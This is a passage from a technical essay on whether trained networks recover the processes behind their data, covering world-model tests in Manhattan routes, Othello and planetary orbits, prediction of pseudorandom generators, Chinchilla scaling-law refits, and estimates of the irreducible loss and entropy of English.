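The method a network learns can depend on details of its design and training. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which changing the architecture or training settings led to different circuits for the same sums. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that multiplication seemed to need a messier method than addition because researchers had analysed it in the wrong terms. Modulo a prime, every number except zero is a power of one fixed number, so a network can multiply by adding exponents. For example,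 modulo 7, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. When the analysis used exponents, the network's method looked much like the one for addition. Failing to find a process inside a network is therefore only weak evidence that the process isn't there.

### Matching the best possible predictor

A source can also involve chance and still have a perfect predictor that researchers can run. *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) used sequences of bits in which the chance of a 1 depends on a varying number of the most recent bits. For example, after a 1 the chance might always be 20%, while after a 0 it might also depend on the bit before. Each sequence had its own randomly chosen rule, so the model had to infer the rule from the earlier bits.

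The best possible predictor is a mixture like Solomonoff's, but restricted to rules of this kind. An algorithm called context tree weighting calculates this mixture's predictions exactly. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks on 64 million sequences of 256 bits each. On 6,000 new sequences, the largest transformer had the same average loss as the algorithm. The largest LSTM, a type of recurrent network, came close, and smaller networks did worse.

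The transformers, trained on sequences of at most 256 bits, failed on sequences of 1,024 bits from the same kind of source. The LSTMs handled the extra length best. A model can therefore have almost no reducible loss on its training distribution and still do badly on what most people would call the same task.

Grau-Moya and colleagues also trained networks on the output of random computer programs, to get closer to Solomonoff's full method. Nobody can compute the perfect predictor for that source. All the networks beat a benchmark based on program length, but the benchmark is loose, so beating it doesn't show how much reducible loss remained. Transformers trained on this data did slightly better on a separate set of algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings.

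These scores are averages over many sources, and they guarantee less when the mix of sources changes. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* proves a bound for a test in which no source is more than C times as common as it was in training. Even an ideal predictor for that test makes some errors while identifying the source. Up to a constant factor, the model's total error, averaged over the test, exceeds the ideal predictor's by at most log C + Cη, where η is the model's average excess loss on a training sequence. If η is 0.01 bits and C is 1,000, the second term is 10 bits. The bound gives developers a reason to add training data for rare but important tasks.

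### Pseudorandom numbers

Many programs generate "random" numbers by repeatedly applying the rule

$$x_{t+1}=(a\,x_t+c)\bmod m$$

With a = 5, c = 3 and m = 16, starting from 1, the rule gives 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0 and so on. Odd and even numbers alternate, and the remainders after division by 4 repeat the pattern 1, 0, 3, 2, even though the numbers look irregular. In binary, the last digit repeats every two steps, the last two digits every four, and the last three every eight.

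*(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* (Tao, Doshi and colleagues, 2025) trained transformers on such sequences and tested them on values of a and c that had not appeared in training. With m fixed at 2,048, a transformer with one layer and one attention head was enough to predict the sequences. Its accuracy jumped at positions 2, 4, 8 and later powers of two in the sequence. It had learned to look back by the largest power-of-two number of steps that fits in the context, copy the binary digits that must repeat, and work out the rest from other earlier numbers.

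Tao and colleagues' two-layer model reached 100% accuracy for an m of 2³², about 4 billion, once it had read enough of the sequence. The amount it had to read grew roughly as the fourth root of m, so multiplying m by 16 doubled it. When m was new to the model, the task needed at least three layers, and the largest m they tried was about 65,000. There, one part of the network estimated m from the largest number it had seen so far.

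A model can reach 100% accuracy late in the sequence without having learned the task completely. When m is a known power of two and the sequence visits every number before repeating, three numbers are enough to solve for a and c. In the example, the first two differences are 7 and 3, and 5 is the only a that gives 3 when multiplied by 7 modulo 16. A perfect predictor would make no mistakes from the fourth number onwards. The transformers learned a slower method that relies on repetition, so they had a high reducible loss early in each sequence.

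Some generators are harder to predict because they hide part of each number and scramble the rest. *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* (Tao and Barkeshli, 2025) showed that transformers can predict these too. For one such generator with m = 2¹⁶, about a million training sequences were enough, covering 0.2% of the possible combinations of a and c. With a simpler generator that revealed only one bit of each number, the model still predicted the next bit correctly 95% of the time after 256 numbers.

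For scrambled sequences, the context needed for 90% accuracy grew as half the square root of m, from 128 numbers for an m of 2¹⁶ to 1,024 for an m of 2²², the largest that Tao and Barkeshli tried. They used 5.4 billion tokens of training data for the larger generator, ten times as much as for the smaller one, though they didn't establish that this was the minimum. NumPy, a popular Python library, uses a generator of this family with an m of 2¹²⁸ by default. If the trend held, a model would have to read about 9 billion billion numbers before it could predict the next one that accurately.

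When m was 2²⁰ or more, training on the target generator alone made almost no progress within the available budget. Training succeeded when it started from a network already trained on a smaller generator and initially included a few of that generator's sequences. The network could therefore represent the solution, but training didn't find it without the easier task. These results don't threaten cryptography, because the generators aren't designed to be secure.

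### How accurate predictions can come from a wrong map

Suppose two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full, and a model gives every column a probability of 1/7 at every turn. The model contains no information about the board, yet its prediction is a legal move in over 99% of positions. If the players choose at random among the columns with space, its probabilities are exactly right until the first column fills.

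Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, use this game to explain how a model can predict nearly every step without recovering the process. Many different positions allow the same next moves, so a model can treat them as identical and still predict the next move correctly. The difference matters only many moves later, when the model no longer has the information it needs. They prove that a model with exactly the right set of possible next tokens in every context also has the right set of possible longer sequences. However, a model that is only nearly right about next tokens can be badly wrong about longer sequences.

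They tested this on directions through Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example gave a start, a destination and a list of moves such as "north" or "east". One set of examples used shortest paths between the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides. A second varied the length of each street to imitate traffic, and a third used random walks. The researchers trained transformers of 89 million and 1.5 billion parameters and kept the better one for each set.

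All three models almost always gave a legal next turn, and a simple classifier could identify the current intersection from their internal activity more than 90% of the time. The first of two stricter tests checked whether a model allowed the same continuations after two different routes to the same intersection, with the same destination. The second checked whether it allowed the continuations that are possible at one intersection but not at another. A perfect model scores 1 on both tests.

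| Training routes | Training tokens | Same place, same continuations | Different places distinguished | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 10% chance of a detour per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 120 million | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 8% |
| Shortest paths with varied traffic | 1.7 billion | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 3% |
| Random walks | 4.7 billion | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% |

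The detour test sometimes replaced the model's chosen turn with another legal one that still left a way to reach the destination. When each turn had a 1% chance of being replaced, the share of valid routes from the shortest-path model fell from 99% to 69%. Its training routes were about 40 tokens long, so roughly a third of routes would have included a detour. Most routes with a detour therefore seem to have failed.

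Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map that best fitted each model's routes. Even the map from the random-walk model had streets pointing in impossible directions and passing over other streets. To rule out occasional errors as the cause, they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model's. The resulting map was much closer to the real one.

Variety in the training routes seems to have mattered more than quantity. The traffic model had 14 times the data and 17 times the parameters of the shortest-path model, but did no better. The random-walk model was the same size as the traffic model and had less than three times as much data, yet it handled detours far better. Unlike shortest paths, random walks include pointless turns and what follows them.

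### Othello boards

In the board game Othello, players place discs on an 8 by 8 board and flip their opponent's discs. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained transformers on lists of moves and found that a classifier could read the state of the board from the networks' internal activity. Many people took this as evidence that next-token prediction can recover a process that the data never show directly.

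Vafa and colleagues ran their two tests on two of Li's models. The model trained on artificial games did well on both and kept playing almost perfectly after forced detours. The model trained on championship games did badly on both and failed at the first detour, although the two models had scored about equally on the older tests. As in Manhattan, the network learned less about the rules from skilled, purposeful examples.

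In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network uses the Othello board when it learns something new. They created small tasks in which every board had a random label of 0 or 1, trained networks on a few examples, and checked whether the networks gave the same label to different move orders leading to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, a transformer that had already learned to predict Othello moves scored 0.703, and one with no previous training scored 0.708.

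When the researchers trained models to draw the board, the drawings were often wrong but still implied the right set of legal moves. These networks seem to keep only as much of the board as they need for the next move. This is consistent with Li's finding, because a classifier can extract information that the network doesn't readily use in a new task. "Recovering the process" can therefore mean that the information is present, that long continuations are correct, or that new learning builds on the information. Evidence for one of these doesn't establish the others.

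### Planets without gravity

Vafa and colleagues ran a similar experiment with planets. They simulated 10 million sequences of planetary positions, totaling 20 billion tokens, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position, so the typical error was less than 1% of the typical spread in positions.

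They then trained the same network further to output the force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best described its answers. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is one of the masses, and three of the five didn't include the distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from a model given the true masses, positions and velocities.

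A network can predict orbits without computing forces. Johannes Kepler showed in the 17th century that planets move in ellipses, decades before Isaac Newton explained why. A network that uses earlier positions to work out the ellipse and how fast the planet moves along it can predict the next position as well as one that computes gravitational forces.

The force test is also somewhat unfair. The force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, but a planet much lighter than its sun follows almost the same path whatever its mass, so its positions contain very little information about that mass. This could explain why the network got the size of the forces wrong, but it doesn't explain why its predicted forces didn't depend on distance.

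In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute the failure to the original experiment's setup, which divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token. As a result, the network treated neighbouring bins as unrelated at the start of training. Even after training, the best linear prediction of the true coordinates from the network's token representations explained only 86% of their variation. With distance represented so poorly, the network could hardly discover a law that depends on it.

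In a simpler test with waves, Liu and colleagues found that doubling the number of bins required about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. They then dropped the bins and had the network predict coordinates as continuous numbers. The original researchers had tried this and got worse results, because small errors build up as the network predicts from its own outputs. Liu and colleagues added noise to the training contexts, which made the network more robust to these errors. Continuous prediction then did better than bins at every amount of data they tested.

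With a long context, the network fitted ellipses. With a context limited to the most recent positions, the paper reports that it developed internal representations of Newtonian forces. A short context makes it hard to fit an ellipse, but Newton's laws need only the current position and velocity.

This is good evidence that the original failure was not due to a general limit on transformers. But Liu and colleagues used simpler data, with one planet and a sun of the same strength every time. They also chose the short context because they already knew that earlier data isn't needed to apply Newton's law. A scientist studying an unknown process wouldn't know which restriction to impose. Log loss alone wouldn't justify restricting the context, because a longer context can't raise the irreducible loss.

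### Combining skills

*Limits of Transformer Language Models on Learning to Compose Algorithms* (Thomm, Camposampiero and colleagues, 2024) tested whether transformers that already have two skills can easily learn to combine them, as a person who can look up a word and copy its neighbour usually can after one explanation. In one task, the last two characters of each word point to the next word to visit, and the model has to list the right-hand neighbours of the words it visits. Separate tasks trained the model to follow the pointers and to copy the words forwards and backwards.

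A transformer with 150 million parameters learned all the practice tasks perfectly. To learn the combined task, it needed about a million examples, roughly ten times as many as it needed for all the practice tasks together. Leaving out the practice tasks made little difference, so the network apparently relearned the skills from scratch. A simple search program with the individual skills built in needed only one example to learn to combine them. In three other tasks, including multiplication, the transformer also needed more data to learn the combination than to learn the parts.

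Thomm and colleagues also trained a smaller network, with 28 million parameters, to produce intermediate answers partway through its layers. It learned the task from 300,000 examples, while the larger network, without this guidance, learned nothing useful from the same number. This fits Malach's theorem that showing a learner the intermediate steps can make a hard function easy to learn.

All the networks eventually learned the combined task, so the experiment shows that learning it took many examples, not that it was impossible. The networks started with no other knowledge, and a model trained on millions of explanations of how to combine methods may need far fewer examples. The same researchers found that GPT-4 and Gemini were unreliable when given only instructions and a few worked examples, but those models date from 2024 or earlier.

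### Playing better than the teachers

Chess models trained to imitate weak players can play better than those players, although a perfect imitation should play only as well as they do. In *Transcendence* (2024), Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained transformers on online games between players rated below a set limit. Models trained with limits of 1,000 and 1,300 reached ratings of about 1,500 when they almost always chose the move with the highest predicted probability. A player rated 500 points above an opponent takes about 95% of the points in their games.

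Suppose that in some position each player finds the best move 40% of the time and makes each of five mistakes 12% of the time. A perfect predictor of the players' moves assigns exactly these probabilities. It finds the best move as often as the players do if it picks moves at random according to those probabilities, but every time if it always picks the most likely move.

Developers can also choose something in between by adjusting the "temperature", which controls how strongly the model favours likely moves. At a temperature of one half, the model squares every probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. The best move then has a probability of 0.16 / (0.16 + 5 × 0.0144), or 69%.

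The gain comes from averaging, much as a vote among many people can be more accurate than any one of them. Averaging helps only when mistakes differ from one player to the next, or from one occasion to the next. If 60% of players make the same mistake in a position, that mistake is the most likely move, and the model plays it every time. The model trained on games by players rated up to 1,500 did not clearly surpass them, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to a lack of diversity in its training data.

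Averaging also removes rare good moves along with rare mistakes. If one player in a thousand sees a winning sacrifice, a model that always picks the most likely move will never play it. So averaging can help a model make fewer errors than its teachers on tasks that many of them sometimes get right, such as arithmetic or spelling. It can't produce an idea that none of them had, or favour one that only a few had.

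### From small tasks to text

The networks in these experiments had unusually thorough training data. Nanda's network trained thousands of times on 30% of all possible sums, and the pseudorandom experiments used about a million sequences from a single generator. Training text covers most of the skills people use in writing far less thoroughly. Text also resembles shortest paths more than random walks, because people write with a purpose and edit out many of their mistakes. If the Manhattan result applies to text, a model could become very good at continuing ordinary text and still do badly after an unusual passage.

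However, text often states rules outright. The planet network had only coordinates to learn from, while a language model can read Newton's law of gravitation in a physics textbook, along with thousands of worked examples. Text also describes the same thing in different contexts. A street may appear in directions, a news report and a novel, and a model that represents it consistently can improve its predictions of all three. The largest transformer in the Manhattan experiment had 1.5 billion parameters, and nobody has shown how the errors would change in a far larger network trained on both routes and text.

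Vafa and colleagues applied one of their tests to language models in 2024, using puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the seating. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often gave different answers about which further clues would be consistent, and scored only 0.21 out of 1. GPT-4 is now an old model, so this score is weak evidence about current systems. The test is still useful because it doesn't require the true probabilities of text. Researchers only need two descriptions of the same situation to check whether the model gives the same answers for both.

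## How the loss on real text falls, and where it might stop

Nobody knows the true probabilities for real text, so researchers train models of many sizes, plot the losses and look for a formula that fits. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's loss falls as a power law in the number of parameters, the amount of training text or the amount of computation, as long as nothing else is the bottleneck. Under a power law, multiplying the amount of text by ten always divides the loss by the same number, so each further reduction of that proportion requires ten times as much text.

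Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, write Kaplan's formula for N parameters and D training tokens as

$$L(N,D)=\left(\frac{A_N}{N^{\alpha_N/\alpha_D}}+\frac{A_D}{D}\right)^{\alpha_D}$$

where the other letters are constants. With unlimited text, the second term in the brackets vanishes and the loss is a pure power of N. With unlimited parameters as well, the loss is zero. No model with a limited context could get there, since many passages have more than one reasonable continuation. The formula can therefore only be an approximation over some range of sizes.

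### The Chinchilla formula and its constants

In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind replaced Kaplan's formula with one that has a floor, E:

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

They fitted the constants to over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, trained on 5 to 500 billion tokens. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce this fit in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They recovered 245 of the runs from a figure in the original paper, using the colour of each dot to estimate the loss to within about 0.01. They excluded five runs that had very little text for their size and unusually high losses, and fitted the formula to the other 240.

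| Fit | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann, 2022 | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 |

The constants differ mainly because Hoffmann's fitting program averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which made it stop before it had found the best constants. One of the paper's lead authors confirmed this. The early stop also explains why the paper's margins of error were so small that justifying them would have taken about 600,000 training runs. The paper also rounded β to 0.28, which makes the data term about 13% too large at 100 billion tokens.

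The model called Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the refitted constants, its loss in nats per token should be

$$1.8172+\frac{482.01}{(70\times10^{9})^{0.3478}}+\frac{2085.43}{(1.4\times10^{12})^{0.3658}}=1.8172+0.0815+0.0752=1.9739$$

The same calculation for a model with ten times the parameters and ten times the text, and for Hoffmann's constants, gives:

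| Constants | Parameters | Tokens | Floor | Size term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refit | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.8172 | 0.0815 | 0.0752 | 1.9739 |
| Refit | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.8172 | 0.0366 | 0.0324 | 1.8862 |
| Hoffmann | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.6934 | 0.0852 | 0.1423 | 1.9209 |
| Hoffmann | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.6934 | 0.0390 | 0.0738 | 1.8062 |

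According to the refit, the floor makes up 92% of Chinchilla's loss, and the rest comes almost equally from too few parameters and too little text. Because of the remaining 0.157 nats, Chinchilla typically gives the right token a probability about 15% lower than a predictor at the floor would. For the larger model, the probability is about 7% lower. The larger model takes about 100 times as much computation to train as Chinchilla, and its reducible loss is 56% lower, but its total loss is only 4% lower.

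Each halving of the reducible loss takes about seven times the parameters and seven times the text, or roughly 50 times the computation. To come within 0.01 nats of the floor, a model would need about 210 trillion parameters and 2,300 trillion tokens. If the formula holds, the loss keeps getting closer to the floor as the model and its training data grow, but never reaches it.

The two fits also imply different ways to divide computation between parameters and text. Training computation is roughly proportional to N × D, so 1% more parameters takes about as much extra computation as 1% more text. With the refitted constants, either would lower Chinchilla's loss by about 0.00028 nats, so its ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is close to the best one. With Hoffmann's constants, 1% more text would lower the loss by 0.00041 nats and 1% more parameters by only 0.00029. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate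 that the best ratio under those constants would be about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicts the Chinchilla paper's two other methods and the ratio DeepMind used for Chinchilla.

### Whether E is the irreducible loss

A floor of 1.8172 nats is 2.62 bits per token. If E were the irreducible loss, even a perfect predictor would on average be slightly more uncertain about the next token than about the roll of a fair die.

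The estimate of E is much less certain than its four decimal places suggest. Hoffmann's constants give the 700-billion-parameter model in the table a loss of 1.806, which is below the refitted floor. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) reports another fit, to 217 of the smaller runs, which puts the floor at 1.91 when minimising errors in the loss and 1.89 when minimising errors in its logarithm. Estimates of E from this one set of experiments therefore span 0.21 nats, which is more than Chinchilla's entire reducible loss under the refit.

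Part of the difference comes from Hoffmann's mistake, but the refit is also uncertain. Its standard error for E is 0.03, so the floor could easily be 0.06 higher or lower, and Chinchilla's reducible loss could be from about 0.1 to 0.2 nats. That standard error is also valid only if the formula has the right shape.

Even a precise value of E might not be the irreducible loss, because E also includes any loss that networks of this kind can't remove at any scale. The value also applies only to Hoffmann's mixture of text, way of dividing text into tokens, and context length. To compare models that use different tokens, researchers usually give the loss per character or per byte, which are almost the same for plain English text.

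### People as predictors

In Shannon's guessing game, a person keeps guessing the next letter of a text until the guess is right. The numbers of guesses are enough to recover the text, because an identical twin who received only the numbers 1, 1, 4, 1 could make the same guesses in the same order and stop at the right ones. The text therefore has no more entropy than the list of numbers.

Suppose the person is right on the first guess 80% of the time, on the second 10%, and on the third and fourth 5% each. The entropy of these numbers is

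$$0.8\log_2\frac{1}{0.8}+0.1\log_2\frac{1}{0.1}+2\times0.05\log_2\frac{1}{0.05}=1.02\text{ bits per letter}$$

and the entropy of the text can't be higher. Shannon also derived a lower limit, but it holds only if the person always guesses the letters in the right order of likelihood. With 100 letters of context, his limits were about 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. Scheibner and colleagues note that later experimenters got tighter limits by having people bet on the next letter. Modern models' losses at the same context length fall within Shannon's limits.

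Language models overtook people at next-token prediction early. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (Shlegeris et al., 2022) compared people with GPT-2-large and GPT-Neo-1.3B, which were small models even at the time, on a collection of web pages called OpenWebText. People's top guesses were right less often, and they also did consistently worse on perplexity, which is the log loss converted into a number of equally likely options (a die has a perplexity of 6). This is hard to reconcile with Branwen's 2020 estimate that people were at least 0.4 bits per character ahead of the best models, although that estimate was for letters in ordinary prose and the later comparison was for tokens on web pages.

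*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) cautions that the models may have predicted text better than people did because they store more general knowledge than any person does. Web pages are full of product names, place names and standard phrases, and a model trained on millions of pages has an advantage in predicting them. The paper also notes that models that predict better than people may still be poor at planning.

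People's scores give an upper limit on the entropy of English, and even small models have since lowered that limit, so human performance isn't the floor, whatever the reason for the models' lead. We can't use people's guesses to work out how far the floor lies below today's best models.

### Estimates from recent models

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated a floor for the loss from models that other groups had released, as part of a study of how much language models disagree. For educational web pages and a context of 512 bytes, or about 85 words, they extrapolated a floor of 0.593 bits per byte. The best public model they tested, Kimi-K2-Base, reached 0.638.

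They then checked whether their conclusions would change if the floor lay anywhere between these two values. At the top of that range, Kimi-K2-Base would already be a perfect predictor for contexts of this length, while at the bottom, 7% of its loss would be reducible. They chose this range to test their results, and the true floor could be below 0.593.

Their experiments show that the floor is hard to estimate from the losses of small models. They trained a family of models with up to 170 million parameters, covering 78 combinations of model size and amount of data, and fitted a Chinchilla-style formula to the losses. The formula's typical error was 0.0193 bits per byte with the floor fixed at 0.593, and 0.0200 with it fixed at 0.638. The formula therefore fits almost as well with the higher floor, which Kimi-K2-Base has already reached, as with the lower one.

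Ravanbakhsh and colleagues did ask which floors the data supported for another collection of text, web pages from August 2026, which few of the models could have seen in training. They fitted the losses of public models from five families. The best-fitting floor was 0.458 bits per byte, with a nominal 95% range from 0.375 to 0.508. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base had already reached 0.481, and the floor can't be higher than a loss a model has reached, so the researchers had to cut the range off there. Depending on which of the remaining floors is right, between 0% and 22% of that model's loss is reducible.

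In another comparison, they also measured losses below an older estimate of the floor. That estimate was 0.630 bits per byte for C4, a collection of web pages from 2019, but GLM-4.5-Base scored 0.602 and DeepSeek-V3-Base scored 0.621. The estimate may have been too high. The models may also have seen some of the pages in training, since a model that remembers a page can predict it better than any model could predict a new page from the same source.

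Memorization can't fully explain the low losses, though. GLM-4.5-Base did about 15% better on the pages from 2026 than on the pages from 2019. The newer sample was probably easier, because the researchers had selected long passages of ordinary prose. The lowest achievable loss differs between collections of English, so "the entropy of English" has no single value.

### The floor for very long contexts

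Shannon thought his results levelled off once people could see about 100 letters. In 1990, Wolfgang Hilberg argued that they fitted a curve that keeps falling in proportion to one over the square root of the context length. If that continued forever, the entropy of the next letter would approach zero. The nth letter would add about 1/√n units of new information, so a text of n letters would contain about 2√n units. A text 100 times as long would therefore contain only ten times as much information.

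People can't play the guessing game with a context of 10,000 characters in a reasonable time, but language models can. Scheibner and colleagues found that a model's loss on web pages was still falling at about that length. On Hilberg's curve, the loss at 10,000 characters would be a tenth of the loss at 100, but the measured loss fell much more slowly. The results are therefore compatible with the loss eventually approaching zero, but not at Hilberg's rate.

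Scheibner and colleagues found that as the context grew, the model became almost certain about a larger share of tokens and slightly less uncertain about the others. These two changes contributed about equally to the fall in loss. During training, the losses at short contexts quickly reached nearly their final values, while those at long contexts improved slowly.

A falling loss doesn't quite prove that the irreducible loss is falling too, because the model's loss also includes its own errors, which might shrink as it sees more of the text. Scheibner and colleagues therefore also looked for long-range links directly, by counting pairs of characters at each distance. On web pages, a character still carried a little information about another thousands of characters away. At long distances, this information fell by only about 8% each time the distance doubled. On Wikipedia, the link between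 distant characters was weaker and seemed to drop faster beyond about 1,000 characters.

These links could arise simply because each page has a topic. A page about fishing contains fishing words throughout, so any two parts of it are statistically related, and a model can infer the topic with more certainty as it reads further. Scheibner and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the links, because the loss would then level off once the topic was clear, and on web pages it did not. However, they kept only web pages of at least 4,096 tokens, which may contain more repetition than ordinary pages do.

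Poetry was much harder to predict than web pages. The evidence that its loss levels off is weaker, because it comes from about 6,000 passages instead of more than 60,000, and the maximum context was half as long. Scheibner and colleagues can't tell whether the difference comes from poetry itself or from how much of each kind of text the models had seen in training.

Nobody has established whether the entropy of language levels off above zero. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* explains why this is hard to determine. The information in a passage of m characters has two parts, one that grows in proportion to m and one that grows more slowly. The entropy per character of an endless text depends only on the proportional part. The two parts can't be reliably separated in a text the length of a novel, so the study fits only the slower kind of growth.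 In one novel of nearly 600,000 characters, a power of the logarithm of m fitted better than a power of m, but across many texts the two forms were hard to tell apart.

For a given length of context, the floor on a language model's loss can be well above zero, even if the entropy per character approaches zero in an endless text. People write texts of finite length, and the beginning of each one is hard to predict because its topic, author and purpose are still uncertain.

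### Why the curve is a power law

The Chinchilla formula describes how the loss falls but doesn't explain why. Cagnetta and colleagues derive the effect of more data from two properties of the text. Their derivation builds on the idea described earlier, that more data lets a model use longer contexts.

The first step is to measure how strongly tokens at a distance n are linked. For every pair of tokens, they count how much more or less often the pair occurs at that distance than it would by chance, and they put the results in a large table. They measure the strength of the main pattern in the table, which falls with distance roughly as n^−β. (This β has nothing to do with the one in the Chinchilla formula.)

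The model can use a token n places back only if this pattern is stronger than the sampling noise, which is about 1/√D for D training tokens. Setting the two equal gives the longest usable context:

$$n^{-\beta}=D^{-1/2}\quad\Rightarrow\quad n^{*}=D^{1/(2\beta)}$$

The other property is how much a longer context helps. Cagnetta and colleagues assume that the entropy of the next token, given the n tokens before it, approaches its final value H∞ as n^−γ. Substituting the longest usable context for n gives the loss:

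$$L(D)-H_\infty\;\propto\;(n^{*})^{-\gamma}=D^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$$

The derivation assumes that once a model has enough data to use tokens at a certain distance, it quickly learns to use them well, so its remaining loss comes mostly from the tokens it can't yet use. In a test of this assumption, errors on predictions from contexts of up to 12 tokens did shrink faster than the overall loss when data was plentiful.

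They tested the theory on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

| Text | γ | β | Predicted exponent, γ/(2β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText | 0.265 ± 0.016 | 0.94 ± 0.16 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

On TinyStories, ten times as much text should let the model use contexts 3.7 times as long and reduce the gap between the loss and its floor by 35%. Halving that gap would take about 42 times as much text on TinyStories and about 136 times as much on WikiText.

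The models' losses fell at close to the predicted rates. In a more demanding test of the theory, Cagnetta and colleagues plotted a separate learning curve for each context length, multiplying the loss by n^γ and dividing the amount of data by n^(2β). This rescaling made the curves nearly coincide, though they had looked quite different before. That would be unlikely if the theory's two exponents were wrong, and for the GPT-2-style models the match got visibly worse when the researchers changed the exponents more than slightly.

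The researchers estimated the exponent γ from a well-trained model's losses at different context lengths, because the text alone contains far too many possible contexts to count. This makes the prediction somewhat less independent than it sounds, but it still connects how one model's loss changes with context length to how other models' losses change with the amount of data. Several kinds of network gave similar values of γ.

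The evidence covers only two small collections of text. On WikiText, the correlation between tokens weakens with distance in two stages, and Cagnetta and colleagues used only the exponent for distances up to about 32 tokens. Under their theory, a model trained on enough data to use longer context should start to improve at a different rate, so a power law that fits the measured range may not hold outside it.

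The theory predicts how fast the loss falls but not where it stops. The researchers plotted the rescaled loss without subtracting a floor, H∞, and the curves still nearly coincided. The floor could be zero, or just too small to matter at these scales.

Cagnetta and colleagues mention several other theories that predict power laws. Eric Michaud and colleagues suggest that a model learns many separate skills, starting with the ones needed most often to predict text. If the frequency of the kth most common skill falls as a power of k, the loss from the skills not yet learned also falls as a power of the number learned. Another theory treats the data as points on a surface. With more examples, a new case is closer to one the model has seen, but if the surface has ten dimensions, ten times as many examples reduce the typical distance by only 21%. A third theory concerns superposition, in which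 a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. The overlap causes errors, and a wider network has less of it.

These theories could all be partly right, since some are about the data and others about the network. But it's hard to count the skills in a text or the dimensions of its surface, while Cagnetta and colleagues can measure the quantities their theory needs. The explanation also may not have to lie in the statistics of language, since Maissam Barkeshli and colleagues found power laws in models that learned random walks on graphs, where the data contained no obvious power law.

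### What a fitted curve can show about its limit

Suppose researchers measure the loss at scales x from 1 to 100, and two formulas are available to describe it:

$$2.0+x^{-0.30}\qquad\text{and}\qquad1.9+1.09\,x^{-0.25}$$

The two formulas differ by at most 0.013 over the whole measured range, which is about the accuracy with which Besiroglu and colleagues could read the Chinchilla losses, but their floors are 0.1 apart. A smaller exponent can offset a lower floor, because a curve that falls more slowly but for longer looks much the same over the measured range. At a scale of about 14,000, the formula with the lower floor predicts a loss of 2.0, which no model could reach under the other formula.

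Mlodozeniec and Frei show that this happens with real measurements. They fitted the Chinchilla formula in the standard way to each of four sets of training runs, including the reconstructed Chinchilla runs. They then searched for other constants that fitted at least as well, and extrapolated all the fits to 300 times the computation of the largest run. The most optimistic and most pessimistic fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set, in how much computation a model would need to reach a given loss.

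Some of this spread arises because the standard method often fails to find the best constants. Its fitting error was 2% to 180% above the minimum. But better fitting doesn't remove the problem. On artificial data, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two fits within 1% of the best one that still differed by a factor of about 75. They recommend reporting the whole range of predictions from fits that are nearly as good as the best, and provide an algorithm that computes this range with a guarantee.

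The guarantee applies only if the formula has the right form, and the form is uncertain too. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula that doesn't simply add the effects of size and data. On a large set of runs called Farseer, its error was about two thirds lower than the Chinchilla formula's when predicting larger models, and more than half lower when predicting longer training. But it was hardly more accurate on the runs furthest from the fitted data, which matter most for estimating the floor.

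A formula can also fit the data very well and still have an impossible limit. Yue, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models*, measured how often the right token was the model's top guess. Across 24 models whose sizes spanned five orders of magnitude, minus the logarithm of this frequency followed a power law in model size, with an R² of about 0.99 (1 is a perfect fit). The law has no floor, so it implies that a large enough model would guess every token correctly. No model could do that, because real text is partly unpredictable. The law must therefore fail beyond some model size, but the fit doesn't show what that size is.

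Scaling curves are much better evidence about the near future than about where the loss will eventually stop. If a smooth curve has held across many model sizes, there is good reason to expect the next, somewhat larger model to improve by about the predicted amount. The curve also shows that any floor can be no higher than the lowest loss already reached.

The lowest loss anyone has measured on new text is an upper limit on the floor, apart from sampling error, whichever formula is right. There is no comparable lower limit, because establishing one would require the kind of proof described earlier, that no better predictor exists.

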